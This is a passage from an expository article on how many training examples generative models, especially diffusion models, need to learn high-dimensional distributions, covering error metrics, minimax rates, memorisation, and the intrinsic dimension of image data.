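# How many samples a generative model needs to learn a high-dimensional distribution

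## Distributions, distances and what it means to learn one

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new ones of the same kind, such as images, sounds, sentences or candidate proteins. The examples are draws from a probability distribution that nobody can write down, such as the distribution of all photographs of faces. Training fits another distribution to those examples, and the program can then draw from it any number of times. People who use the output mostly treat it as if it came from the real distribution. How far this is justified depends on how many examples the model had, and on how fast the number it needs grows with the size of one example.

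Let $p$ be the true distribution and $d$ the ambient dimension, which is the number of coordinates in one data point. A 64-by-64 greyscale picture has one coordinate per pixel, so $d = 4096$. The training set holds $n$ points drawn independently from $p$, and the load $n/d$ is the number of examples per coordinate. In *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) describe the model as a procedure that turns samples from a simple reference distribution into samples from an approximation to $p$. The reference is usually a standard Gaussian, which is independent bell-curve noise with variance one in every coordinate. The sample complexity is the $n$ needed to bring the approximation within a stated distance of $p$. In *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, Wu and Cai (2026) ask what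 this number is and whether it can match the lowest that any method could achieve.

### Four measures of error

The count depends heavily on which distance one states. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1. A distribution that always yields 0 and one that always yields 0.001 are at distance 1, the maximum, because the outcome 0 has probability 1 under the first and probability 0 under the second.

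The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two densities under one of them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

For the same coins, with the fair one as $P$, the KL divergence is 0.020. It is infinite if $Q$ gives no probability to something that $P$ can produce. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. Over independent coordinates it adds up, so a thousand such pairs of coins have a divergence of about 20. Some papers report the total and others divide it by $d$, and a training set large enough to make the error per coordinate small can still leave the total very large. The total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so it must be small when the total divergence is small.

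Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the outcomes lie. Picture $P$ as a heap of earth that someone must reshape into $Q$. The distance is the least average haul,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\|x-y\|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the mass of $P$ with the mass of $Q$. The point at 0 and the point at 0.001 are now only 0.001 apart. With tails worth 0 and heads worth 1, the two coins differ by 0.1, since a tenth of the mass must travel a distance of one. A common variant, $W_2$, takes the root of the average squared haul.

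The maximum-sliced distance between two distributions is the largest discrepancy between their projections onto any single line. For example, if a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is compared with one whose standard deviation is 10% larger in every coordinate, the $W_2$ distance between them is $0.1\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 3.2$, but the $W_2$ distance between their projections onto any line is only 0.1.

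Authors differ in how they measure the discrepancy on each line. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, use the Wasserstein distance, so the maximum-sliced version is never larger than the full one. In high dimension, however, the full distance can be much larger than the maximum-sliced one. For distributions inside a ball of radius one, $W_1$ is at most a constant times the maximum-sliced distance raised to the power $2/(d+2)$, and Niles-Weed and Shkrob proved that this power cannot be improved. With $d=100$, and ignoring the constant, a maximum-sliced distance of one millionth still allows a $W_1$ of about 0.76. Their counterexample spreads small differences over many thin discs facing different directions, so any one projection picks up only the few discs aligned with it.

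In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) instead compare projections using smooth test functions whose second derivative is at most one in absolute value. For Gaussians centred at zero, the resulting distance is half the largest difference between their variances along any direction.

A two-dimensional Gaussian shows the main difference between these measures. Suppose the true distribution has standard deviation 1 along the first axis and 2 along the second, and the model has learned 1 along both. If we then change the units of the second axis, every value on it becomes ten times smaller or larger in both distributions.

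| | Second axis × 0.1 | Original units | Second axis × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and learned spread on that axis | 0.2 and 0.1 | 2 and 1 | 20 and 10 |
| KL divergence, truth to model | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Total variation | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Wasserstein ($W_2$) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Maximum-sliced (smooth test functions) | 0.015 | 1.5 | 150 |

Stretching an axis divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio, and therefore the KL divergence, doesn't change. Total variation doesn't change either, because every event keeps its probability. Maillard and Goldt use the more general fact that no invertible transformation of the data changes either quantity. Wasserstein distance, however, is in the units of the data and scales with them. This difference matters a good deal for images. If a model gets the faintest texture wrong by a factor of two, the error adds as much to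 the KL divergence as the same error in a strong feature would, but it adds very little to the Wasserstein distance because the texture barely changes the pixel values.

### Covariance and the spectrum

The coordinates of real data do not vary independently, but we can compute new axes along which they are at least uncorrelated. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the covariance of every pair. It is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, about 8.4 million for the 64-pixel picture. The new axes are eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are directions $v$ with $\Sigma v=\lambda v$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along $v$. The stretched Gaussian has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

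In a power-law spectrum, the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-a}$. The hundredth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the leading one when $a=1$, and a ten-thousandth when $a=2$. Images roughly follow this pattern. Maillard and Goldt found an approximate power law in the spectra of face photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and of patches cut from ImageNet, a large general image collection. Individual pixels have similar variances, so the decay comes from the way pixels vary together. A change in overall lighting shifts thousands of pixels at once, which gives that direction a large variance, whereas a fine checkerboard pattern contributes very little.

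A Gaussian distribution is completely determined by its mean and covariance, so it can be learned with a very simple generative model. Maillard and Goldt estimate the covariance $\Sigma$ from the $n$ examples, add a small constant to its diagonal, and multiply a vector of standard Gaussian noise by the square root of the result. This model is too simple to generate realistic portraits, but mathematicians can compute its errors exactly. Other distributions are not determined by their mean and covariance. For example, a fair coin with values $-1$ and $1$ has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian.

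### How a diffusion model works

Most of the recent theory concerns diffusion models, which generate images, video and, increasingly, text. Training starts by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean example $x$, which gives $y=x+\sigma z$. A little noise makes an image look grainy, and enough noise hides it completely.

Next, a neural network $f$ learns to remove the noise by adjusting its parameters to make the mean squared error $\mathrm{MSE}(f,\sigma^2)=\mathbb{E}\|x-f(y)\|^2$ small at every noise level. The network cannot recover $x$ exactly, because many clean pictures could have led to the same $y$. The best possible denoiser $f^*$ returns the average of these pictures, weighted by their probability given $y$, written $\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$.

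This average also reveals the shape of the distribution. If $p_\sigma$ denotes the density of the noised data, then

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is the score, the direction in which the log-density of noised data rises fastest. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trace the identity to Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961. With this identity, one can estimate the score from a denoiser alone, without writing down the density.

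Generation reverses the noising process. The sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps as $\sigma$ falls towards zero, each time moving the point along the estimated score and adding a little fresh noise. With the true scores and the right starting distribution, this reverse process reproduces $p$ exactly. A deterministic variant omits the fresh noise and halves the score term. Its samples follow the same distribution, but the starting noise alone determines each image, so one can compare two models by giving them the same starting noise.

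How wrong is the learned distribution $p_\theta$ when the denoiser is imperfect? Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved a bound on the KL divergence in terms of the score error, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues restate in terms of denoising:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\;\le\;\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta,\sigma^2)-\mathrm{MSE}(f^*,\sigma^2)\Big)\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma .$$

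The bracket is the excess error, the amount by which the network does worse than the best possible denoiser. The proof compares whole trajectories of the reverse process instead of just their end points. The true and learned processes add the same kind of noise at each step and differ only in the score they use. Girsanov's theorem turns that difference into a KL divergence between trajectories, equal to an integral of squared score errors. Keeping only the end points cannot increase the divergence. Song and colleagues include an extra term for the mismatch between fully noised data and the sampler's starting noise. This term vanishes as the final noise level goes to infinity.

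The stretched Gaussian provides a check. For one coordinate of variance $\lambda$, the best denoiser multiplies $y$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, so it leaves strong signals nearly alone and shrinks weak ones towards zero. A model that has learned variance $\mu$ instead multiplies by $\mu/(\mu+\sigma^2)$. Putting both into the integral gives

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}-1-\log\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right),$$

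which for $\lambda=4$ and $\mu=1$ is 0.807, the very KL divergence in the table. The bound is exact here because the learned denoiser is the ideal denoiser of some distribution, though the wrong one, and Song and colleagues proved that equality holds in every such case.

The factor $\sigma^{-3}$ gives errors at low noise more weight, so an excess error at $\sigma=0.1$ counts a thousand times as much as the same excess at $\sigma=1$. When Song and colleagues trained networks with the bound's weighting, likelihoods improved consistently, but Fréchet Inception distance, a standard measure of image quality, got slightly worse. A model can therefore get closer to the true distribution in KL divergence without producing better-looking images.

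Nobody can evaluate the right-hand side on real photographs, because $f^*$ is unknown. The bound also assumes that the sampler follows the reverse process exactly. Mirafzali and Marinescu list finite step size as a separate source of error, alongside the starting noise and the score. The step-size error shrinks with more computation but not with more data.

### Copying, agreeing and matching the truth

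In practice the network never has access to $p$, only to the $n$ training points, and this opens a trap. Suppose the network could represent any function and training succeeded perfectly. Mirafzali and Marinescu give the resulting denoiser in closed form. It returns a weighted average of the training points,

$$\hat f(y)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

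and the matching score is the empirical score. As $\sigma$ shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the training point nearest to $y$, and the reverse process ends on top of it. This is memorisation: the samples are copies or near-copies of the training examples. If $p$ has a density, a model that only copies is at total variation distance 1 from it and at infinite KL divergence, whatever the size of the training set. In Wasserstein distance it does improve with $n$, since the copies gradually fill the space.

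A model can avoid copying its training data without learning the distribution, so researchers have looked for a stronger test. One candidate is cross-split agreement, meaning that two models trained on disjoint data give nearly the same output from the same noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues observed it in face models trained on about $10^5$ images each. Papers often call this "convergence", although the test does not compare either model with the true distribution. A program that ignores its training data and always emits standard Gaussian noise would pass perfectly. Maillard and Goldt give a less contrived example, in which the data fall into several clusters and both models reproduce the same few. The two models' samples can be very close to each other while the KL divergence from the truth stays large, because both models miss the other clusters.

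Bias and variance make the gap precise. Write $f_D$ for the denoiser that training produces from data set $D$, and $\bar f$ for its average over all the data sets of size $n$ that one might have drawn. Then for each noisy input $y$

$$\mathbb{E}_D\|f_D(y)-f^*(y)\|^2=\underbrace{\|\bar f(y)-f^*(y)\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\|f_D(y)-\bar f(y)\|^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

Averaged over $y$, the left side is the excess error in the KL bound, so the bias and variance across all noise levels together bound the expected divergence from $p$. The variance comes from the random choice of training set. The bias is the error that remains after averaging the denoiser over training sets, and it reflects the restrictions that the architecture and training procedure place on the denoiser. If two models are trained on independent training sets, the bias cancels when their outputs are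 subtracted, and the expected squared difference is exactly twice the variance. How closely the two models agree is therefore a good measure of variance, but it doesn't measure bias.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance, whatever the bias. They treat the visual quality of the samples as a rough indicator of bias that can mislead. To measure bias properly, they use synthetic images for which the best denoiser is known from theory, at least approximately. A model needs both low bias and low variance to match the true distribution. A memorising model has too much variance, while the noise-emitting program has no variance but a great deal of bias.

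Published estimates of how many examples are needed to learn a distribution vary enormously. Wu and Cai cite a worst case exponential in $d$ for distributions assumed only to have some degree of smoothness. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (2026) also cites exponential growth for models that use the exact empirical score, but linear growth for a restricted type of network. Learning a Gaussian takes on the order of $d^2$ or $d$ examples, depending on the distance used to measure error. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) proved that a simple denoiser learns pairwise correlations from a number of examples linear in $d$ but can need at least $d^3$ for higher-order correlations. When a few directions carry most of the variance, the number of examples needed can fall to the order of the effective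 rank (the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest), which may hardly change as $d$ grows.

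## Worst-case rates: dimension, smoothness and intrinsic dimension

The simplest estimate of an unknown distribution is the empirical measure, which puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training examples. A diffusion model that memorises its training set samples from this same distribution. The Wasserstein distance between the empirical measure and the true distribution shrinks as $n$ grows, and a short calculation with volumes shows how fast.

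### How fast the training set approaches the truth

Suppose that the truth is the uniform distribution on a cube of side one in $d$ dimensions. Draw a ball of radius $r$ around every training example. If $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one, the $n$ balls together cover a volume of at most $nV_dr^d$. Now choose $r$ to make this equal to one half:

$$r=\left(\frac{1}{2V_d\,n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

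At least half of the true probability then lies farther than $r$ from every training example. Turning the training set's empirical distribution into the true distribution requires moving that half a distance of at least $r$, so $W_1\ge r/2$. This bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$.

In 20 dimensions $V_{20}\approx 0.026$, and a million examples give $r\approx 0.58$. The Wasserstein error is therefore at least 0.29, in a cube where two random points are typically about 1.8 apart. Halving the bound takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as many examples, or about $10^{12}$ in total. Dividing it by ten takes $10^{20}$ times as many.

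When $d>2$, the training set's error is also no larger than this, up to a constant. Suppose we cut the cube into $2^{kd}$ boxes of side $2^{-k}$. If a box has true probability $q$, the fraction of training examples that land in it typically differs from $q$ by about $\sqrt{q/n}$. Over all boxes these differences add up to at most $\sqrt{2^{kd}/n}$, and correcting them means moving that much mass a distance of order $2^{-k}$. Level $k$ therefore contributes about $2^{k(d/2-1)}/\sqrt n$ to the error. For $d>2$ this grows as the boxes shrink, so the total depends mainly on the smallest boxes worth considering, which hold about one example each. Their side is about $n^{-1/d}$, and the total error is of the same order. In one dimension the large boxes contribute most, and the error falls as $n^{-1/2}$.

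*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) traces both bounds to work by Dudley in the 1960s. It also notes that the lower bound holds for every distribution that puts all its probability on at most $n$ points, even if those points are not random examples. Someone who knew the true distribution and picked the $n$ most representative pictures would still face an error of order $n^{-1/d}$. To beat this rate, a model has to generate something other than $n$ fixed examples.

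### Intrinsic dimension and scale

Real data rarely fill a cube evenly. To handle other distributions, Weed and Bach count balls instead of measuring volumes. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the smallest number of balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ that contain nearly all of the probability. The dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is then

$$\frac{\log N_\varepsilon}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of balls by $2^d$ for the cube, but only by 2 for a smooth curve in the same space. The Wasserstein dimension is the limit, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, of the ratio of the logarithm of the number of balls to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It has upper and lower versions because this ratio may keep fluctuating and because the small remaining probability can be left out in different ways.

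Weed and Bach proved that these two dimensions give upper and lower bounds on the rate at which the training set approaches the true distribution. The two coincide if the data have a density on a smooth surface, a convex body or a self-similar fractal. In those cases, if the intrinsic dimension $d'$ is greater than 2, the error falls essentially as $n^{-1/d'}$, and the exponent doesn't depend on the ambient dimension. If images with 4,096 pixels lay on a five-dimensional surface, halving the error would take $2^5=32$ times as much data.

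The rate can also change as the training set grows. Suppose that the data lie in $m$ small balls of radius $\Delta$, in a space scaled to have diameter one. Weed and Bach proved that the expected $W_1$ error is at most $12\sqrt{m/n}$ as long as $n\le m/(2\Delta)^2$. With ten clusters of radius 0.001, that range extends to 2.5 million examples. Within it, four times the data halves the bound in any ambient dimension, because the main task is to estimate the clusters' proportions. With more data than that, the error inside the clusters starts to matter. If each cluster fills 20 dimensions, halving the error eventually takes about a million times more data.

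Similarly, if the data lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a low-dimensional set, of dimension $d'$, the fast rate $n^{-1/d'}$ lasts until $n$ reaches about $(3\varepsilon)^{-d'}$. For $d'=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 41 million examples. Weed and Bach also constructed distributions whose error follows almost any chosen sequence of slowing rates, so a fast rate on small training sets may not continue on larger ones.

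### What smoothness adds

The empirical measure leaves the gaps between training examples empty. If the true density is smooth, it cannot change much across a small gap, so a learner can fill the gap from the examples around it. The minimax rate measures how much this helps. For a class $\mathcal P$ of distributions, it is the rate at which

$$\inf_{\hat p}\ \sup_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{dist}(\hat p,p)\big]$$

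shrinks with $n$, where $\hat p$ ranges over every possible way of turning $n$ examples into a distribution. In other words, it is the error of the best method on the distribution in the class that suits it least. For densities on a cube with $s$ bounded derivatives, the rates are

$$\mathrm{TV}:\ n^{-s/(2s+d)},\qquad W_1:\ n^{-(s+1)/(2s+d)},$$

where the Wasserstein rate holds for $d\ge3$.

Both formulas come from adding small, hard-to-detect ripples to a density. The construction starts with the uniform density and divides the cube into small cubes of side $h$. In each small cube, it raises the density slightly on one half, chosen by a coin toss, and lowers it by the same amount on the other. A smooth ripple of height $A$ and width $h$ has $s$-th derivatives of about $A/h^s$. These must stay below a fixed limit, so the ripple can be at most about $h^s$ high.

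A small cube contains about $nh^d$ training examples. The ripple moves about $nh^d\cdot h^s$ of them from one half to the other, while chance produces an imbalance of about $\sqrt{nh^d}$. The learner cannot tell which half went up as long as the ripple's effect is smaller than the chance imbalance, which holds up to $nh^{2s+d}\approx 1$. The widest ripples that stay hidden therefore have $h=n^{-1/(2s+d)}$.

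The learner can then do little better than guess in every small cube, and the misplaced probability adds up to about $h^s$, which is the total variation rate. In Wasserstein distance, the misplaced probability only has to move to the other half of its small cube, a distance of about $h$, so the rate is $h^{s+1}$. The $s$ in the exponent's numerator therefore comes from the height of the ripple, and the extra 1 comes from the short distance. In the denominator, $d$ comes from the number of examples per small cube, and $2s$ comes from how small the ripple is compared with chance variation.

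The table gives the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the error in 20 dimensions.

| Bounded derivatives $s$ | Total variation | Wasserstein ($W_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite factor | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 4,194,304 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 10 | 16 | 12 |

With no smoothness, the Wasserstein rate is the same as for copying the training set. As the smoothness $s$ grows, both exponents approach 1/2, the usual rate for estimating a fixed number of parameters. However, a fixed degree of smoothness does not help much when the dimension is large. With two derivatives and 4,096 pixels, halving the total variation distance takes about $10^{617}$ times as much data. The rates also leave out constants, which may grow quickly with $d$.

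### Diffusion models and the minimax rate

Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, proved that a diffusion model can reach these rates, up to logarithmic factors in total variation and an arbitrarily small loss in the Wasserstein exponent. The target density is defined on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and has Besov smoothness $s$, which allows it to be rougher in some places than in others. They assume the density is very smooth near the faces of the cube and stays between two positive constants everywhere inside. The last condition fits images poorly, because it would make any pattern of television static as probable as a face, up to a fixed factor.

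Each layer of the network applies a linear map and sets negative values to zero, and the network has at most $N$ non-zero weights. Oko and colleagues first showed that such a network can match the true score with a squared error of about $N^{-2s/d}$, measured against the noise variance. Fitting the weights to $n$ examples adds a statistical error of about $N/n$. A larger network reduces the first error but increases the second, and both equal $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ when $N=n^{d/(2s+d)}$. The same Girsanov argument that bounds the KL divergence by the score error gives a bound on the total variation distance of the order of the square root of this error, $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. Oko and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order for every method.

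The argument so far gives only the total variation rate. To get the faster Wasserstein rate, Oko and colleagues train a separate network for each of about $\log n$ noise intervals. At high noise the score is smoother, so a smaller network can learn it more accurately. At low noise the score is harder to learn, but an error there moves the sample only a short distance before generation ends. In practice people usually train one network for all noise levels. Oko and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may favour a similar solution by itself, but they did not prove it.

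They also analyse the network that minimises the training loss exactly among all networks of the permitted size, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training finds it. In practice, training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, usually without any limit on the number of non-zero weights. The theorem depends on that limit, because without it the exact minimiser would be the empirical score and the model would memorise. In 20 dimensions with $s=2$, the limit grows roughly as $n^{0.83}$, more slowly than the training set.

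Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real data, have minimax guarantees of the same form. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, credit these guarantees to Liang (2021). They note that diffusion models still often do better in practice, and conjecture that the reason is optimisation, which both theories assume to be perfect. The minimax rate is little help in choosing between two kinds of model that both attain it.

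### Data on a low-dimensional surface

One way to avoid these enormous sample sizes is to assume that the data have few degrees of freedom. Oko and colleagues analyzed the simplest case, in which the data lie on a flat $d'$-dimensional subspace. The Wasserstein rate becomes $n^{-(s+1-\delta)/(2s+d')}$ for any small $\delta>0$, with $d'$ in place of $d$. They drop total variation here because it would be 1 for any model whose points lie even slightly off the subspace.

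Curved surfaces are harder. A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension. Its reach, which measures how tightly it bends, is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius one has reach one. If two sheets of a surface run parallel with a small gap between them, the reach is at most half the gap. All the results below for smooth manifolds require a positive reach and a density on the surface that stays above a positive constant.

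The constant in a bound can still depend on the ambient dimension. *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis, 2024) describes an earlier bound by Tang and Yang that has the right exponent in $n$ but an additional factor $d^{\,s+d'/2}$. For 4,096 pixels, $d'=19$ and $s=2$, this factor is about $10^{41}$. If we set all other constants to one, the bound drops below one only when $n$ passes roughly $10^{318}$, so it is uninformative for any real training set.

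Azangulov and colleagues removed the factor. Their diffusion estimator has a Wasserstein error of $n^{-(s+1)/(2s+d')}$ for $d'\ge3$, up to powers of $\log n$, with constants independent of the ambient dimension. The ambient dimension may grow with the training set, but no faster than some fixed power of $n$. They also require the surface to be smoother than the density, with at least $(s+1)\,d'/(d'-2)$ derivatives.

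Their argument rests on how little of the noise points along the surface. Suppose that $x$ is a clean example, $y=x+\sigma z$ its noisy version, and $u$ another point on the surface. The denoiser weighs $u$ by its distance from $y$, and

$$\|y-u\|^2=\|x-u\|^2+2\sigma\,z\cdot(x-u)+\sigma^2\|z\|^2 .$$

The last term is very large in high dimension, but it is the same for every $u$ and cancels when the weights are normalised. The middle term depends only on the part of the noise that lines up with displacements along the surface. Azangulov and colleagues proved that, even for the best-aligned displacement, this part has length only about $\sqrt{d'}$, up to logarithmic factors, while the full noise vector has length about $\sqrt d$. With $d'=19$ and $d=4{,}096$ pixels, $\sqrt{d'}$ is about 4 and $\sqrt d$ is 64. The denoiser can therefore locate $x$ on the surface with an error that depends on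 $d'$ and hardly at all on the number of pixels.

The estimator that achieves this differs considerably from the networks used in practice. It takes some training examples as centres, finds the small subspace spanned by each centre's neighbours, projects the noisy input onto these subspaces, and combines the outputs of many small networks. For one ordinary network acting on all the pixels, the bound on the squared score error is larger by a factor of $d$. If $d'\le2$, as on a curve or an ordinary surface, this construction is unnecessary because the empirical score, which memorises the training data, already gives a Wasserstein error of about $n^{-1/2}$.

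Fu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds*, wanted to avoid dividing the data into local subspaces beforehand. At high noise, their networks work with patches of the surface about as wide as the noise. At low noise, the network computes the nearest point on the surface with a few rounds of least-squares fitting, and then needs only the $d'$ coordinates around that point. They obtain the same exponent $(s+1)/(2s+d')$ for $d'>2$, again up to logarithms. Their bound also includes a factor polynomial in the ambient dimension, with a power that grows in proportion to $d'$. If the power were exactly $d'=19$, the factor for 4,096 pixels would be about $10^{68}$. Other factors depend on the reach and volume of the surface and on the lowest value of the density. The result also requires an infinitely smooth surface and a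 training set large enough for the low-noise construction to work.

Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, dropped nearly all of these assumptions. They require only that some power of the data vector's length have a finite average, so the data need not lie on a surface, have a density or be bounded. They extended the Wasserstein dimension to such data and proved a rate of roughly $n^{-1/d'}$, where $d'$ is now the extended dimension. The ambient dimension $d$ does not appear in the exponent, but the number of network weights grows as $n$ to a power that increases with $d$.

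Copying the training set also achieves this rate. In their proof, Chakraborty and colleagues fit the network closely to the empirical score. The leading term in their bound is the distance between the training set and the true distribution, and the other terms measure how far the model differs from the training set. A model that memorises is therefore consistent with their theorem. For a smooth density with $d'>2$, their rates are slower than the earlier ones for manifolds, although they describe them as sharper. With $d'=19$ and $s=2$, halving the Wasserstein error takes about 200 times more data at the smooth rate and about 520,000 times more at theirs. They also cite a lower bound showing that without smoothness no method can do essentially better in the worst case. In these theorems, a model's guaranteed advantage over its training set comes from smoothness, not from low dimension alone.

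### Testing the explanation on images

Chakraborty and colleagues also controlled the intrinsic dimension in an experiment. They used BigGAN, an image generator with 128 input coordinates, setting all but 10 or 100 of them to zero so that the pictures of each subject (basenji dogs, soap bubbles and goldfish) had at most 10 or 100 degrees of freedom. They shrank the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels and trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of them. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) to held-out pictures was consistently much lower for the 10-dimensional data than for the 100-dimensional data, and the gap widened slightly as the training sets grew.

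This agrees with the theory, but two features of the experiment make it hard to estimate a rate from the results. All models trained for 50 passes through their data, so a model with ten times as many examples also took ten times as many training steps. Each FID also compared 256 generated pictures with 256 real ones. At that sample size, even two samples from the same distribution have an FID well above zero, and this baseline is probably higher for the more varied 100-dimensional pictures.

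Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension $d'$ of natural images. Goyal and Póczos quote two estimates for ImageNet, at most 19 from a 2019 study and at most 43 from a 2021 study, against more than 150,000 ambient dimensions. They put the more optimistic figure, 19, into the minimax formula. A total variation error of $n^{-1/4}$ then requires $s/(2s+19)=1/4$, so $s=9.5$, and the density would have to be smooth beyond its ninth derivative. With two derivatives the rate is $n^{-2/23}$, and reducing the error tenfold takes more than $10^{11}$ times as much data. The same calculation for the other estimate and for Wasserstein distance gives the following.

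| | $d'=19$ | $d'=43$ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives needed for $n^{-1/4}$, total variation | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Derivatives needed for $n^{-1/4}$, $W_1$ | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Data factor for a tenfold smaller error with $s=2$, total variation | $10^{11.5}$ | $10^{23.5}$ |
| Data factor for a tenfold smaller error with $s=2$, $W_1$ | $10^{7.7}$ | $10^{15.7}$ |

The total variation figures are optimistic, since they apply only if the learner already knows the surface. The Wasserstein figures are better but still imply large sample sizes.

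Models seem to learn faster than this in practice. Goyal and Póczos work out from published scaling experiments that FID falls roughly as $n^{-0.54}$ when model size and computation grow along with the data. FID is a squared distance, so the distance itself falls roughly as $n^{-0.27}$, close to the $n^{-1/4}$ of the calculation. However, FID compares only the means and covariances of features that another network extracts from the images. A model can get these right long before it gets the whole distribution right, so the FID trend does not show that the total variation distance falls at this rate.

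Goyal and Póczos cite measurements by Henighan and colleagues that bear more directly on the density. The reducible part of the training loss fell as $n^{-0.30}$ for images with 64 dimensions and as $n^{-0.26}$ for images with 256. The worst-case exponent for the squared score error, which bounds the KL divergence, is $2s/(2s+d)$. With $s=2$ this would be 0.059 and 0.015, a fourfold drop, whereas the measured exponent hardly changed. Intrinsic dimensions of about 9 and 11 would fit the measurements, but higher dimensions with more derivatives would fit equally well, so the measurements do not show that low dimension is the cause.

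Low intrinsic dimension alone therefore does not explain why image models succeed. With the published estimates of $d'$, the theorems give practical rates only if the density is also extremely smooth, and no one has shown that it is. Images may still be learnable at realistic sample sizes, because a minimax rate describes the hardest distributions in a class, which here are densities covered in tiny independent ripples. Goyal and Póczos argue that real distributions seldom look like that, and that learning would be much faster if the set of plausible distributions were sparser.

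Using a single dimension in the formula is also a problem because the dimension of image data seems to depend on scale. The gap between 19 and 43 may be a sign of this, or it may only reflect different methods of estimation. A white square sliding sideways across a black background is a clearer example. Its position, a single number, determines the picture. If the square moves by $u$, the picture changes in two thin strips whose area is proportional to $u$, so the distance between the two pictures, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, is proportional to $\sqrt u$. A ball of diameter $\varepsilon$ therefore contains only a stretch of positions of length about $\varepsilon^2$, and covering the whole path of pictures takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ balls, as many as for a two-dimensional surface. For movements smaller than a pixel, the brightness of the edge pixels changes in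 proportion to $u$, so the distance is also proportional to $u$ and the path becomes one-dimensional.

The dimension of photographs also depends on the scale. Camera noise affects the pixels almost independently, so at the scale of that noise the data spread into all $d$ dimensions. Image files then round each pixel, usually to one of 256 levels, which leaves a finite number of possible pictures. By Weed and Bach's definition, the lower dimension of any distribution on a finite set is zero. But there are about $10^{9864}$ possible 64-by-64 greyscale pictures, too many for any training set to benefit from this zero dimension. The dimension probably also differs between pictures, since a photograph of a blank wall can vary in fewer ways than one of a crowd.

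The power-law spectra that Maillard and Goldt found in faces and image patches fit this account, because the number of directions with noticeable variance keeps growing as the threshold falls. They are weaker evidence, though, because a spectrum measures variance along straight directions, and even a one-dimensional curve can bend through many of them, as the path of the sliding square does.

The dimension of images is also hard to measure at a fine scale. Ignoring constants, a million points on a 19-dimensional surface are typically about half the surface's diameter from their nearest neighbours. An estimate based on distances between neighbours therefore describes the coarse shape of the data, and cannot be used to predict how fast a model would keep learning once it had enough examples to resolve the details.

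## Distributions built from small parts

The number of samples needed also doesn't grow exponentially with dimension when the coordinates depend on one another only in small groups. For example, suppose $d$ yes-or-no values form $d/2$ independent pairs. A table with the probability of every possible data point has $2^d$ entries, but $d/2$ tables with four entries each, one for each pair, determine the whole distribution.

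Estimating a table with $q$ entries from $n$ examples leaves an expected KL divergence of about $(q-1)/(2n)$ when $n$ is large, which is $3/(2n)$ for a pair. Since KL divergence adds up over independent pairs, the total is

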